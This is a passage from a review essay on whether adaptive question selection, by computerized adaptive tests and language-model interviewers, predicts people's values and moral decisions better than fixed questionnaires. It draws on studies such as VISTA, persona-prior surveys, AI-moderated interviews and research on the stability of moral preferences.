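Earlier simulations had suggested that adaptive selection could halve the length of forced-choice tests. Lin and colleagues point out that those simulations typically compared adaptive tests with tests made of randomly chosen items, which are rarely used in practice. Their own item bank also left the program little to choose from, because each test used 240 of the 279 available adjectives and most of them discriminated poorly. A choice between two words gives less information than a rating, so the early estimates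 that guided the selection were unreliable.

To stop people from simply picking the more flattering word, the program paired only adjectives that people had rated about equally flattering. Stricter matching left fewer pairs and made the scores slightly less precise. An interview that asks respondents to choose between a loyal act and a fair one would face similar limits, because their choice reveals little about their priorities if one act is obviously nicer.

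People with unusual profiles benefited more from adaptation, as in Montgomery and Cutler's simulations. So a well-designed fixed form may be good enough for comparing group averages, while adaptive selection is more useful when the interviewer needs accurate scores for individuals far from the average. Lin and colleagues suggest starting with a fixed set of questions and adapting only once the estimates are reliable, or starting from other information about the person.

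### Predicting answers to a values survey

The largest saving comes from *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026), a system that learns a person's values from a few survey answers and uses them to personalize a language model. It represents each person by 32 numbers, which it learns from the survey data, and estimates its uncertainty about each number. It uses EPIG to choose the questions whose answers should best predict a set of target answers, and stops when the best remaining question scores below a certain fraction of that respondent's first question.

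The main test used American and British answers to the World Values Survey, which covers topics such as religion, politics, immigration and ethics. Xu and colleagues trained the system on 3,956 people and tested it on 848 others. They turned each item into a choice between opposing statements, such as that religion is or isn't important in the respondent's life. For each person in the test, VISTA could choose from 131 items and then predicted eight answers it hadn't seen.

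Xu and colleagues report accuracy as a share of the gain from using a respondent's entire answer history. One question recovered 43.5% of this gain, and two recovered 70.1%. VISTA stopped after an average of 8.1 questions, having recovered 93.5%, and continuing to ten questions did not significantly improve accuracy.

The paper compares VISTA with a standard CAT that chose questions by Fisher information and stopped once its standard error fell below 0.30. The CAT asked an average of 6.7 questions and achieved 31.2% of the gain. The best of five stopping thresholds raised this to 42.2%. The paper's appendix gives somewhat lower figures for the CAT, but VISTA performs much better in both sets of results.

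Those percentages make the difference look bigger than it is. On the same people and answers, VISTA was 1.65 percentage points more accurate than the CAT at its best threshold. If 1.65 points is the difference between 93.5% and 42.2% of the gain from a person's full questionnaire, then the full questionnaire added only about three more correct predictions per hundred. VISTA got most of that gain from eight questions. Many of the answers were predictable from what most people say, which leaves little for any interview to add.

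The CAT was also handicapped by measuring only one trait, since no single scale can describe someone's views on religion, economics and science. Its stopping rule made this worse. A standard error of 0.30 takes about 11 units of information, of which the prior supplies one. To reach that in 6.7 questions, the CAT needed about 1.5 units from each, which is possible only with items that discriminate extremely well. It had probably found a cluster of closely related questions, perhaps about religion, and measured that one attitude precisely while learning little about the person's other views. Each system also made its own predictions, so VISTA's lead reflects a better model of people as well as better questions.

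Xu and colleagues ran the same comparison on two other datasets. PrimeX contains 858 Americans' opinions on subjects such as medicine and risk, and their general beliefs about the world. Food2D contains simulated users who differ in how much they like spicy and vegetarian food, and who choose between dishes with some randomness.

| Dataset | Questions asked by VISTA | Gain recovered | Questions asked by the CAT | Gain recovered |
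|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | 8.1 of 131 | 93.5% | 6.7 | 31.2% |
| PrimeX | 8.4 of 33 | 62.5% | 9.6–10 | 58.3% |
| Food2D | 14.7 of 20 | 95.6% | 10.0 | 93.4% |

On PrimeX, the CAT was ahead after three questions and VISTA after ten, and their results at the stopping point were statistically indistinguishable. The CAT's stopping rule was useless there because its typical standard error never fell below 0.61. Reaching a standard error of 0.30 in ten yes-or-no questions would require every item to have a discrimination of at least 2, even if all the items were perfectly placed.

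On Food2D, the CAT stopped sooner, but VISTA learned more from all 20 comparisons. By then, VISTA had recovered 91.3% of what perfect knowledge of the user's tastes would give, compared with 74.1% for the CAT. The percentages in that row don't show this difference because each is a share of what that system learned from all 20 comparisons.

All of these tests replayed existing data. The World Values Survey respondents had already finished the questionnaire, so nobody took an eight-question interview, and the other hundred or so questions may have influenced their answers.

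The results are also more informative about values in general than about loyalty. VISTA distinguished people mainly by religious traditionalism. The British respondents had also completed a Moral Foundations questionnaire, which the researchers kept out of the training data. People's positions on VISTA's main dimension correlated moderately (0.49) with their average score for loyalty, authority and purity, which doesn't isolate loyalty. To learn about loyalty in particular, an interviewer would have to include loyalty questions among the targets.

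### When a fixed set overtakes an adaptive one

*Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (Wang, Wu and Zeevi, 2026) used the same survey but tested the conventional methods under conditions more favorable to them. Its method starts from 2,058 personas, each a profile of a real American who had answered more than 500 questions in another study. GPT-5-mini estimates the probability that each persona would give each answer to every survey question, so new questions need no calibration sample. The program treats a new respondent as one of these personas, starts with a probability for each persona, and updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule after every answer.

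The researchers used 91 questions with four answer options. They picked five as targets, the same for everyone, and let the program choose questions from the other 86. The test covered 17,692 people. They also calibrated several CATs, including some that measured several traits at once, on more than 70,000 other people.

CAT predicted answers better when it measured several traits instead of one. After five questions, the better single-trait CAT gave a geometric mean probability of 34.2% to the answer the respondent had chosen, compared with 35.2% for the best multi-trait CAT and 36.1% for the persona method. These means are calculated from the paper's logarithmic scores, and a blind guess among four options would give 25%. Measuring several traits thus closed about half the gap between the single-trait CAT and the persona method, which suggests that VISTA's lead would also have been smaller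 against a multi-trait CAT.

The next table compares three ways of choosing questions with the persona method. The fixed set was the same for everyone, and the program built it in advance by repeatedly adding the question expected to help most.

| Questions asked | Adaptive | Fixed set | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36.1% | 35.4% | 35.6% |
| 10 | 36.6% | 36.1% | 36.0% |
| 15 | 36.8% | 37.1% | 36.2% |
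| 20 | 36.8% | 37.6% | 36.4% |
| 30 | 36.9% | 37.5% | 36.6% |
| 50 | 36.9% | 37.2% | 36.8% |
| 86 (all) | 36.9% | 36.9% | 36.9% |

Adaptive selection was best with five or ten questions, but the fixed set was better from 15 onwards. The fixed set did best at 20 questions, where it also beat asking all 86. But with simulated respondents who answered exactly as the personas predicted, adaptive selection beat the fixed set at every length below 86, and its predictions kept improving with more answers.

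So the likely cause is error in the personas. Suppose a secular respondent who puts her family first gives early answers that resemble those of religious traditionalists. An adaptive program will then ask questions that distinguish between kinds of traditionalist, and each answer will refine a wrong guess. A fixed set of questions covers a wider range of topics whatever she says, so it has a better chance of correcting the mistake.

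Adaptive selection doesn't always work best in short interviews. Lin and colleagues found no advantage at short lengths, and Montgomery and Cutler found that the advantage grew with length. The effect of length can depend on the accuracy of the response model, because a longer interview gives the program more opportunities to tailor its questions if the model is accurate, but also more opportunities to choose questions based on a mistaken estimate if it is wrong. An interviewer that gets its answer probabilities from a language model is more likely to have a wrong model, so it should probably adapt for the first ten questions or so and then switch to a varied fixed set. None of these studies tested that combination.

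The differences are again small. The typical probability of the right answer is about two percentage points higher for the best entry in the table than for the worst. Choosing questions well matters less here than how hard it is to predict people's answers to five particular questions.

### What the population already reveals

These systems need fewer questions partly because they use correlations between people's answers, and a fixed questionnaire can use those correlations too. Adaptive interviewing differs only in choosing the next question based on the respondent's earlier answers.

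Bose and colleagues separated the two in their experiments on how people like an AI assistant to explain things. Their system, CAPE, learns from complete preference profiles which preferences go together, then chooses up to five questions for each new user. They tested it on medical, mathematical, social and common-sense problems. For each problem it could ask about 15 preferences, such as humour, formal definitions or real-world examples. A typical user cared about only two to four of them. A language model then wrote an answer to suit the predicted profile, and another model call graded how well the answer suited the user. An answer that ignores the user's preferences scores 0%, and one written with full knowledge of them scores 100%.

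A baseline that asked no questions and assumed everyone has average preferences scored 72–82%. After five questions, CAPE scored 77–87%, which was four to six points higher depending on the type of problem. Much of what looks like successful personalization therefore came from assuming average preferences.

They then tested the system with parts removed. Without the learned correlations, results stayed close to the population average however many questions the system asked, because it could learn about only one preference from each answer. With the correlations, five randomly chosen questions closed 21% of the remaining gap between average preferences and full knowledge. Five adaptively chosen questions closed 24%, about as much as six random ones, so adapting saved about one question, roughly the same as on Montgomery and Rossiter's short scales.

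Changing the question in response to an answer does not help by itself. CollabLLM, a model trained to hold more interactive conversations, varied its follow-ups at least a quarter of the time but scored only 20–26%. Another model, trained by reinforcement learning to ask useful questions, asked everyone the same sequence of questions on the mathematics problems. In the other three areas, it scored worse than a baseline that asked nothing and assumed average preferences. CAPE, which has about 12,000 parameters, outscored both of these eight-billion-parameter models.

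CAPE's simulated users had preferences about style. Moral values could be easier or harder to predict from one another than style preferences are. If loyalty to family and loyalty to country are nearly separate, as some of the factor analyses suggest, an answer about one will save few questions about the other.

Surveys can also ask fewer questions by using population patterns to predict the answers of people who weren't asked. *Whom to Query for What* (2026) describes a method that chooses both the next question and who should answer it, then uses similarities between people to fill in the missing answers. On one survey dataset, with 10% of people answering in each round, its predictions were 17.1% better than the strongest alternative's after one round and 12.6% better after four. Having a language model fill in the missing answers did not reliably help when it had no explicit information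 about how the population was structured.

Relying on population patterns to ask fewer questions makes the results less accurate for unusual respondents. If a respondent is fiercely loyal but holds opinions that loyal people rarely hold, a five-question interview may describe the typical loyal person better than it describes her.

### The effort each question takes

The number of questions doesn't show how hard they are to answer. A CAT favours questions a person is about equally likely to answer either way, so a pupil taking one finds few questions easy, and a respondent in a values interview could face one difficult dilemma after another.

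In Montgomery and Cutler's experiment, six adaptive questions replaced ten fixed ones, so respondents would save no time if each adaptive question took 67% longer to answer than a fixed one. Bose and colleagues' adaptive method saved only one question in six, so the time saving would disappear if each question took 20% longer.

An even split in the response model doesn't necessarily mean that the decision is hard, though. Half of the people with average loyalty agree that it is wrong to report a brother's tax fraud. Each of them may hesitate and could give either answer. Or half may be immediately sure that it is wrong and the other half immediately sure that it isn't, because of something the loyalty scale doesn't measure. Both cases give the same curve and Fisher information, so the interviewer needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as response times or the respondent's account of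 how hard the choice was.

Selecting questions by expected information gain avoids some difficult ones, because a question that leaves everyone torn has an expected gain close to zero. But the method can still select painful questions, since these can also be informative.

Lin and colleagues asked their participants how often both adjectives in a pair had seemed equally like them, or equally unlike them. They had expected the adaptive test to produce more of these choices, but found no significant difference (p = 0.42). In the two adaptive groups, about 22% and 26% of people said it happened at least three quarters of the time, compared with 29% and 26% in the two fixed groups. This is mildly reassuring, but both tests drew most of their pairs from the same few hundred adjectives and gave almost equally precise scores, so there was little reason for them to feel different. The finding also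 may not apply to questions about values, since deciding whether to report a brother is much harder than choosing between "quiet" and "artistic".

These studies can't show whether shorter adaptive interviews make people less likely to drop out. Montgomery and Cutler asked everyone to complete the full battery so they could check the scores from the short version, as did Montgomery and Rossiter. Xu and colleagues and Wang, Wu and Zeevi used answers people had already given. Measuring drop-out requires an experiment in which the adaptive group can stop early.

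Respondents also spend almost no time waiting for the next question when the item bank is calibrated. Montgomery and Rossiter's software selects an item in less than a hundredth of a second.

If adaptive questions turn out to be tiring, the interviewer can choose easier ones, meaning questions whose answers are more predictable. Each such question provides less information, as the formula for Fisher information shows: a²P(1 − P), where a is the item's discrimination and P is the probability of a yes. The table assumes yes-or-no items with equal discrimination and an accurate estimate of the respondent's position.

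| Chance of the likelier answer | Information per item, compared with an even split | Items needed to match ten evenly split ones |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 10 |
| 70% | 84% | 12 |
| 80% | 64% | 16 |
| 90% | 36% | 28 |

Moving from an even split to 70% adds only two items to every ten, which may be worthwhile if it makes the interview more pleasant. At 90%, the interview has to be nearly three times as long as with an even split.

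A more direct approach is to choose questions by expected information per second. Suppose a family dilemma should provide 0.40 bits and takes 40 seconds to read and answer, while a one-line rating should provide 0.13 bits and takes eight seconds. The dilemma provides more information per question, but five ratings take the same 40 seconds and could provide up to 0.65 bits. The actual total would be lower because the ratings would partly repeat one another. Montgomery and Cutler mention that some versions of adaptive testing already use response times.

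Neither approach accounts for discomfort. A woman whose brother is in prison for fraud may answer the tax question quickly and predictably but still find it uncomfortable.

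## Do an AI interviewer's follow-up questions beat fixed ones?

In an ordinary AI-led interview, the language model reads the conversation so far and writes a follow-up question without calculating how informative it would be. If a respondent says she would report her brother for fraud only if it had hurt somebody, the model might ask whether she has ever faced a choice like that. This approach is much simpler than scoring questions by expected information gain (EIG), and it lets people explain themselves in their own words.

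AI interviewing also works on a very large scale. In December 2025, Anthropic had its language model Claude interview users about their hopes and fears for AI. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports responses from 159 countries in 70 languages, and The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* puts the total at 80,508 people in seven days. Anthropic says its software also identifies themes in the answers and picks out quotations, and that researchers check the results.

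The experimental evidence that follow-up questions bring out more of what a person thinks is much stronger than the evidence that they make her decisions easier to predict.

### Fuller answers

In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025), Barari, Angbazo and colleagues gave 1,800 Americans a web survey about national problems, the economy, news sources and their jobs, randomly assigning each person to one of three versions. The first had no follow-ups. In the second, a chatbot sorted each open answer into a category and asked the respondent to confirm it. In the third, the chatbot asked people to elaborate or clarify. It could ask only one follow-up per question, because earlier research suggested that too many would make people skip questions.

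The experiment appeared in *Survey Research Methods* in August 2026. The chatbot's questions produced more detailed and informative answers, but respondents rated the experience slightly worse. They also tended to accept the chatbot's category when it was wrong. A values interviewer that asks "So loyalty matters more to you than fairness?" may likewise get a yes from someone who disagrees. The chatbot was a version of GPT-3, so a current model might ask better questions, but people would presumably still tend to agree.

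Some people say much more to an AI interviewer than others do. A November 2026 column in The Irish Times reports that early AI interviewers used by Nesta, a British innovation agency, got short, thin answers, and that some respondents used ChatGPT to look up the "right" ones. Later versions let people reply by voice. People interviewed in languages other than English then said far more than they had in face-to-face interviews, but people sceptical of AI still gave short answers. If scepticism about AI is more common among people with particular values, an AI interviewer will learn least about those people.

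*AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared adaptive and fixed interviews about replacing windows and doors. The researchers preregistered their analysis. An interviewer running on GPT-5.1 questioned 139 homeowners, and another 154 answered fixed questions on the same topics with no follow-ups. Both groups answered aloud.

People in the adaptive interviews said 952 words on average, compared with 609 in the fixed ones, and covered more topics. Both groups enjoyed the interview about equally. Twenty-four adaptive interviews revealed about 112 distinct customer needs, compared with 76 from 24 fixed interviews and 109 from 24 interviews by professional human moderators. So follow-ups are useful when researchers don't yet know which considerations matter to people. For example, an interviewer studying loyalty might discover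 that many respondents care whether anybody got hurt, and researchers could then write items about it.

### Predicting dilemmas from an hour's interview

*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) tested whether such interviews help a model predict moral decisions. A DeepSeek model asked 46 adults ten open questions on fixed topics, such as their fears, how they cope with stress, and times when their values conflicted. It then wrote three to five follow-ups about anything that seemed unclear, inconsistent, emotional or characteristic, quoting the person's words where possible. People typed their answers, which took about an hour. They then answered 25 dilemmas adapted from psychology experiments such as the trolley problem and games about dividing money.

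The last 26 participants also answered four follow-up questions that were the same for everyone. One asked them to name a rule they usually follow and describe a time they broke it. Su and colleagues could therefore compare adaptive and fixed follow-ups for the same people.

GPT-5 then used different parts of each person's interview to predict their answers to the dilemmas. The researchers compared these predictions with two baselines. One was GPT-5's predictions without any information about the person, and the other was the most common answer among the other participants. Random guessing would score about 25%.

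| Basis of the prediction | Correct, all 46 people | Correct, the 26 with both kinds of follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the person | 39.2% | 36.5% |
| Ten core answers | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Core answers and adaptive follow-ups | 40.0% | 40.2% |
| Core answers and fixed follow-ups | – | 39.4% |
| The interviewer's summary of the person | 38.8% | 38.5% |
| Most common answer of the others | 40.7% | 42.6% |

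Adaptive follow-ups beat fixed ones by less than one percentage point, a difference that could easily be chance. They gave better predictions for 12 of the 26 people, and fixed ones for the other 14. Predicting the most common answer worked better than either, but that is possible only if other people have already answered the same dilemma. For a new dilemma, the fairer comparison is with a model that knows nothing about the person. On the full sample, the whole interview improved on that model by only 0.8 points.

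The main comparison included only 26 people, so it can rule out large effects but not small ones. The 95% confidence interval for the advantage of adaptive follow-ups runs from −2.8 to +4.2 points. One more correct answer out of 25 adds four points, so adaptive follow-ups probably improve the score by no more than about one dilemma per person. Su and colleagues say their intervals exclude improvements of more than about three points, but that describes the comparisons using all 46 people better than this one.

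Su and colleagues' main comparison could have missed a gain of three points. A gain of that size would not be trivial, since a person's entire questionnaire added only about three correct predictions per hundred in Xu and colleagues' test on the World Values Survey.

The comparison also wasn't perfectly balanced. The fixed follow-ups came after the dilemmas, so people may have answered them with their recent choices in mind, which could have helped the predictions. But the fixed questions and answers were typically about a quarter shorter than the adaptive ones.

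### What was missing from the interviews

GPT-5 could have failed because the interviews lacked the right information or because it used the information badly. To find out which, Su and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, examine all 453 wrong predictions on the 17 multiple-choice dilemmas. For 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's actual choice over the alternatives. In the rest, GPT-5 had missed a relevant passage, failed to combine several, or drawn the wrong conclusion from one. A second model, from OpenAI, found no such evidence for 91% of the wrong predictions.

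In 60% of the cases that make up the 85%, the auditor found a related passage in the transcript, but it didn't settle the matter. For example, a respondent might tell the interviewer that her family got her through the worst years of her life. That has some bearing on whether she would report her brother's fraud, but she could mean it and still report him.

The auditor also knew which predictions had been wrong, and this probably affected its judgment. It found useful evidence for 63% of a sample of correct predictions but only 15% of the wrong ones. Su and colleagues therefore ran a second audit in which Claude saw only the transcripts and the dilemmas. It found relevant evidence in 52% of cases, most of it weak. The person had said something explicit about the kind of situation in the dilemma in only nine of 782 cases.

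The blind audit gives the stronger evidence against the interviews. Where Claude Opus 5.5 found relevant evidence, the option it favoured was the person's real choice only 35% of the time, while the most common answer was right in 48% of the same cases. Claude Opus 5.5 is much newer than GPT-5, so using a better model to read the transcripts would probably not have solved the problem.

People's answers to some of the dilemmas may also have been hard to predict from any interview. Five pairs of dilemmas posed the same trade-off in two ways, such as a smaller reward now or a larger one later, with a different kind of reward in each version. People took the same side in both versions only 33% of the time. They may have had good reasons for switching sides, but a general description of their values would not reveal those reasons.

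The interviews did contain information about personality. GPT-5 made two guesses at each person's type in the Myers-Briggs system, which sorts people into 16 types. With only the ten core answers, it found the self-reported type of 15 of the 46 people. Adding the adaptive follow-ups raised this to 25. Among the 26 people with both kinds of follow-up, it was right for 17 with the adaptive ones and 12 with the fixed ones.

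Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews reveal traits but not how people decide. The claim about traits needs more support. The confidence interval for the improvement on Myers-Briggs types runs from 4 to 39 points, and participants could report two types if they were unsure. The follow-ups barely improved predictions of the Big Five, another standard set of personality traits, raising the match from 60.4% to 61.7%.

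### Predicting reactions to advertisements

Deng and colleagues found a similar result with a larger sample and a very different subject, windows and doors. After the interviews, participants rated two mailed advertisements and two commercials on five-point scales and ranked two sets of marketing claims. A language model then predicted each person's responses from their interview, demographic details and answers to some questions about their personality as a consumer.

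The predictions scored 0.743 for people who had the adaptive interview and 0.742 for those who had the fixed one, where 1 is a perfect match. In both groups, the average error was about one point on the five-point scale. For the rankings, where guessing would score 0, the predictions scored 0.345 for the adaptive group and 0.344 for the fixed group.

The fixed interviews in this study had no follow-ups, so people in the adaptive group said over 50% more, but the extra material made no measurable difference. The published intervals imply a margin of error of about 0.02 for the difference in rating scores. That is larger than the 0.012 to 0.016 that the interviews and personality questions together added to what demographics alone could predict. The study therefore can't rule out that follow-ups help as much as the whole interview does, though it shows that any benefit is small in absolute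 terms.

Reactions to a commercial are also quick and intuitive, and the model's written explanations were more analytical than people's. This mismatch might matter less for moral dilemmas, which people often think over before answering.

In a better-known study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults by voice for two hours each. Models given the interviews predicted people's answers to surveys and experiments better than models given only their demographics. But everyone had the same kind of interview, so the study can't show whether adaptive follow-ups contributed. Deng and colleagues also point out that the interviews covered some of the same subjects as the surveys, such as political views, which makes those survey answers fairly easy to predict.

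### Five minutes about stealing bread

An interview about the decisions themselves may do better than one about a person's life in general. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 question people for up to five minutes about when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. They prompted GPT-4 to ask the most informative question it could, but did not measure how informative its questions were. The 121 participants were in four groups of about 30. GPT-4 posed specific cases to one group, yes-or-no questions to another, and open questions to a third. The fourth group wrote a paragraph about their views instead.

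Participants then judged new cases, and GPT-4 estimated how likely each person was to approve of the theft. Its estimates were significantly better with the interviews than with no information about the person. They were not significantly better than estimates based on people's own paragraphs, although with 30 people per group the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. No group answered fixed questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4's questions were better than a good prepared list.

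Unlike Su and colleagues' interviews, these improved predictions of moral judgments, most likely because the questions and the test cases were about the same thing. If a person explains that stealing bread to feed her family is acceptable but stealing it to hurt the company isn't, she has given a rule that applies directly to the next case.

Questions may also remind people of considerations they would not have thought to mention. People who wrote their own paragraphs rated how well they had covered the issue at 5.4 out of 7, then lowered the rating to 4.8 after seeing the test cases.

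Li and colleagues also tried replacing the human participants with simulated ones, such as a follower of Kant. In the other two tasks, recommending articles and checking email addresses, the methods that worked best on simulated people also tended to work best on real ones, but this was not true in the moral task. This is a reason to be cautious about methods such as BED-LLM, which researchers have tested mainly on simulated users.

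### Do stated values predict choices?

People's descriptions of what they want don't always match what they choose. One of Li and colleagues' participants wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu. If stated values have little connection with choices, asking better questions about values won't help much in predicting decisions.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, asked 55 Americans to complete the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire and then a 120-item questionnaire about what to do in everyday situations. The situations came from advice forums on Reddit, and language models wrote four possible actions for each, with each action representing a different one of Schwartz's ten values. In one example, a separated father wants to take his three-year-old son to his new partner's house, although he had agreed to discuss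 such introductions with the mother first. The mother can insist on being consulted about all future plans, propose a meeting to clarify the agreement, focus on how much fun the boy will have, or remind the father of the family's traditions.

Among the 47 people who passed the attention checks, stated values and chosen actions had a modest correlation of 0.41. This figure appears to come from comparing the group's average ratings of the ten values with how often the group chose each value. With only ten pairs of numbers, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8. Comparing averages also doesn't show whether the people who rated a value highest were the ones who acted on it most.

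The options may have weakened the relationship. Most people, whatever their values, would probably propose the meeting in the example because it seems likely to work. Similarly, Blumenau and Lauderdale found that the details of their vignettes mattered more than the moral foundations behind them.

Huang and colleagues also repeated five situations with the options in a different order, and people gave the same answer 69.4% of the time. If the changes were random, even a perfect model of each person could predict only between 69% and 83% of such choices. Su and colleagues didn't repeat their dilemmas, so nobody knows the limit for those. But if it is near this range, better questions might have raised their prediction accuracy well above the roughly 40% they achieved.

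### What to ask when the aim is to predict decisions

An AI interviewer meant to predict decisions should mostly ask about similar decisions. The clearest evidence is a further test in which Deng and colleagues gave the model a person's ratings of one advertisement, with her explanation, and had it predict her ratings of another of the same kind. This raised the adaptive group's score from 0.743 to 0.787, a gain over three times as large as that from the half-hour interview and personality questions.

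An AI interviewer's follow-up questions may help less with moral dilemmas than with advertisements. Some of the improvement for advertisements probably came from learning how generously each person rates things in general. For rankings, where generosity doesn't matter, the improvement was small and could have been due to chance. Responding to a moral dilemma, such as what to do about a brother's fraud, is more like ranking options than rating them.

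Su and colleagues recommend short scenarios that force the same trade-off as the decisions being predicted, questions about what people have done instead of what they believe in, and examples from every area of life that the predictions will cover. Their own fixed follow-ups partly did this by asking about past compromises and broken rules. GPT-5 cited those answers more often than the adaptive ones, but the answers did not make its predictions more accurate. Questions about past behaviour therefore probably need to cover situations much closer to the decisions being predicted.

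To predict how a respondent would treat colleagues who break the rules, an AI interviewer would do better to start with the dilemma about the nurse whose friend has been making mistakes that injure patients than to ask what loyalty means to her, which would probably produce a thoughtful answer of little use. If the respondent says she would warn the friend first, the interviewer can change one detail at a time. Would she still do so if a patient had died, or if she disliked the colleague making the mistakes? Her answers show when she stops putting loyalty first, which helps the interviewer predict what she would do in the next case. A language model's ability to improvise is useful here because the detail worth changing depends on the reason she gives.

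No study has tested this kind of interview against an equally specific set of fixed dilemmas. In a fair test, researchers would keep some dilemmas out of the interview, ask a few of them twice to measure how consistent people are, and compare the predictions with guessing the most common answer. They would also need far more than 26 people. Reliably detecting a three-point advantage in a study with 25 dilemmas, like Su and colleagues', would take roughly 75 to 100 people, each answering both follow-up and fixed questions.

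When an assistant needs to know what a user would want in a particular case, it can ask her about that case. Su and colleagues advise against letting an AI rely on an interview to make value-laden choices for someone without checking with that person first.

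## When moral judgments do not fit the model

An adaptive interviewer chooses questions by predicting how a respondent will answer, so errors in its response model affect both what it asks and how it scores the answers. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) identifies three assumptions that such methods usually make. The first is that preferences stay the same during the interview, which fails if a few dilemmas change a respondent's mind about reporting her brother. The second is that the response model can represent her preferences, which fails if it has only a single loyalty score and she is loyal only until somebody gets hurt. The third is that her answers contain limited noise, so that she would usually answer the same dilemma the same way twice.

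### How often people change their answers

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Each person took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients in each. Six pairs came up in every session, and the researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their features to make the repeated pairs harder to recognize. The larger of their two studies recruited 82 people, and the analysis covers the 52 who gave at least 300 answers.

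In one repeated pair, patient A is underweight, has waited five years, supports one elderly relative, and would gain 10 years of life. Patient B is obese, has waited three years, supports nobody, would gain 20 years, and could work twice as many hours after the transplant. Participants chose A 53% of the time. People departed from their own usual choice 12–14% of the time on this pair and two other controversial ones, but at most 1% of the time on three pairs with an obvious answer. Only five of the 52 participants were perfectly consistent across all six pairs.

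These percentages understate how often two answers from the same person differ. Someone who picks A eight times out of ten departs from her usual choice 20% of the time, but two of those ten answers drawn at random will differ 36% of the time. For the controversial pairs, the published averages and spreads imply that a person's answers on two occasions differ about one time in five.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency. On the pair above, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. They were least consistent when the weights that best explained their answers rated the two patients nearly equal. This complicates adaptive selection, because close choices also reveal the most about a person's weights. A response model can allow for inconsistency on close choices only if people are about as inconsistent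 as it predicts.

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session's answers and compared the models' predictions for 5.76 million possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person from different sessions agreed 80% of the time on average, only slightly more than the 73% for models of two different people. Some disagreement is unavoidable when each model is trained on about 60 answers. When the researchers replaced people's answers with those of a perfectly consistent rule, models from different sessions still agreed only 89% of the time.

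The researchers take the gap between 80% and 89% as evidence that people may change how they decide from one session to the next. Keswani and colleagues also report that many participants' weights in this study varied significantly between sessions. But if someone has fixed priorities and answers close calls inconsistently, the models fitted to each session will also disagree, so noise alone could explain much of the gap.

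A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), does more to separate change from noise. It analysed 404 people who had completed at least three of five sessions. Depending on the pair, people departed from their usual choice 6–20% of the time. Sessions further apart agreed slightly less (a rank correlation of −0.12), which would not happen if the departures were only noise. Some people's priorities therefore probably did change, but noise seems to be the bigger problem over two weeks.

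Some participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have been tired, in which case their early answers are a better guide to their values, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case their later answers are better. The researchers point out that it's impossible to tell which from the choices alone.

These studies mostly compare answers from different days, so they don't show how often people change their minds during one short interview.

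### Simulated respondents who break the assumptions

Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested adaptive selection on simulated respondents. Each respondent had a random weight between −1 and 1 for each patient feature and chose the patient with the higher weighted total. The patients had 3 to 15 features, and each interview had 5 to 50 comparisons. A program estimated the weights from the answers and used the estimates to predict the choices in 1,000 new comparisons. The researchers averaged the results over 50 simulated respondents for each setting.

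The researchers compared random questions with two adaptive rules. BALD chooses the comparison with the highest expected information gain. The boundary rule chooses the comparison closest to a tie under the current estimate of the weights, much like uncertainty sampling. When all three assumptions held, both rules beat random questions in every case. The researchers then broke the assumptions one at a time.

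| What the simulated respondent does | Where adaptive selection wins | Where it ties or loses |
|---|---|---|
| Changes preferences partway through | Few features, an early change or a mild one | Ten features and a large change after 20 or 30 comparisons |
| Decides by if-then rules | Many features (BALD only, and by a small margin) | Few features |
| Lets one feature alter the weight of another | Few such interactions | Many interactions |
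| Uses features that the program can't see | Few missing features | Many missing features |
| Makes a random error when comparing totals | BALD, even with a lot of noise | The boundary rule, with a lot of noise |
| Draws slightly different weights for each answer | Very small variation | Almost every other level of variation |

The timing of a change matters a lot. When simulated respondents went from using five features to using only the most important one after ten comparisons, BALD overtook random questions within about ten more comparisons. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, neither adaptive rule beat random questions in the rest of the interview, and they sometimes did worse. When respondents kept their four most important features, both rules stayed ahead. Adaptive selection would eventually recover even from a large change, but researchers use it because they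 can't ask many questions, so the interview may end before it recovers.

The two kinds of noise are harder to compare than they appear in the table. With five features, the totals of two randomly chosen patients in this simulation typically differ by about 5 points. BALD beat random questions from about 20 comparisons onwards when the random error had a standard deviation of 2 points. Redrawing the weights, even at a noise setting of 1, typically shifts the difference between two patients by about 4 points. Part of the contrast therefore comes from the amount of noise, but the kind of noise also matters. An error of fixed size does less damage when two patients are very different, so a program can limit the damage by choosing such pairs. Redrawn weights, however, add the most noise to those pairs.

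### Why a change goes unnoticed

Suppose an automated interviewer wants to know whether a respondent puts loyalty above fairness and whether she puts care above fairness. It starts with even odds on each preference, treats the two as unrelated, and has plenty of dilemmas about each. People who put loyalty above fairness give the loyal answer 80% of the time, and others give it 20% of the time. The same percentages apply to care.

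She gives the loyal answer to two dilemmas, which raises the probability that she puts loyalty first to 94%. Her answers about care alternate, so the corresponding probability for care keeps moving between 50% and 80%. Another loyalty question would now gain an expected 0.07 bits, while a care question would always gain at least 0.18. In a 12-question interview, the interviewer therefore asks ten questions about care and two about loyalty.

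Suppose one of the care dilemmas changes her mind about loyalty. The interviewer asks no more questions about loyalty, so its final estimate is still 94%. With random selection, it would probably have asked about loyalty four or five more times, and four answers against loyalty would have lowered the estimate to 6%.

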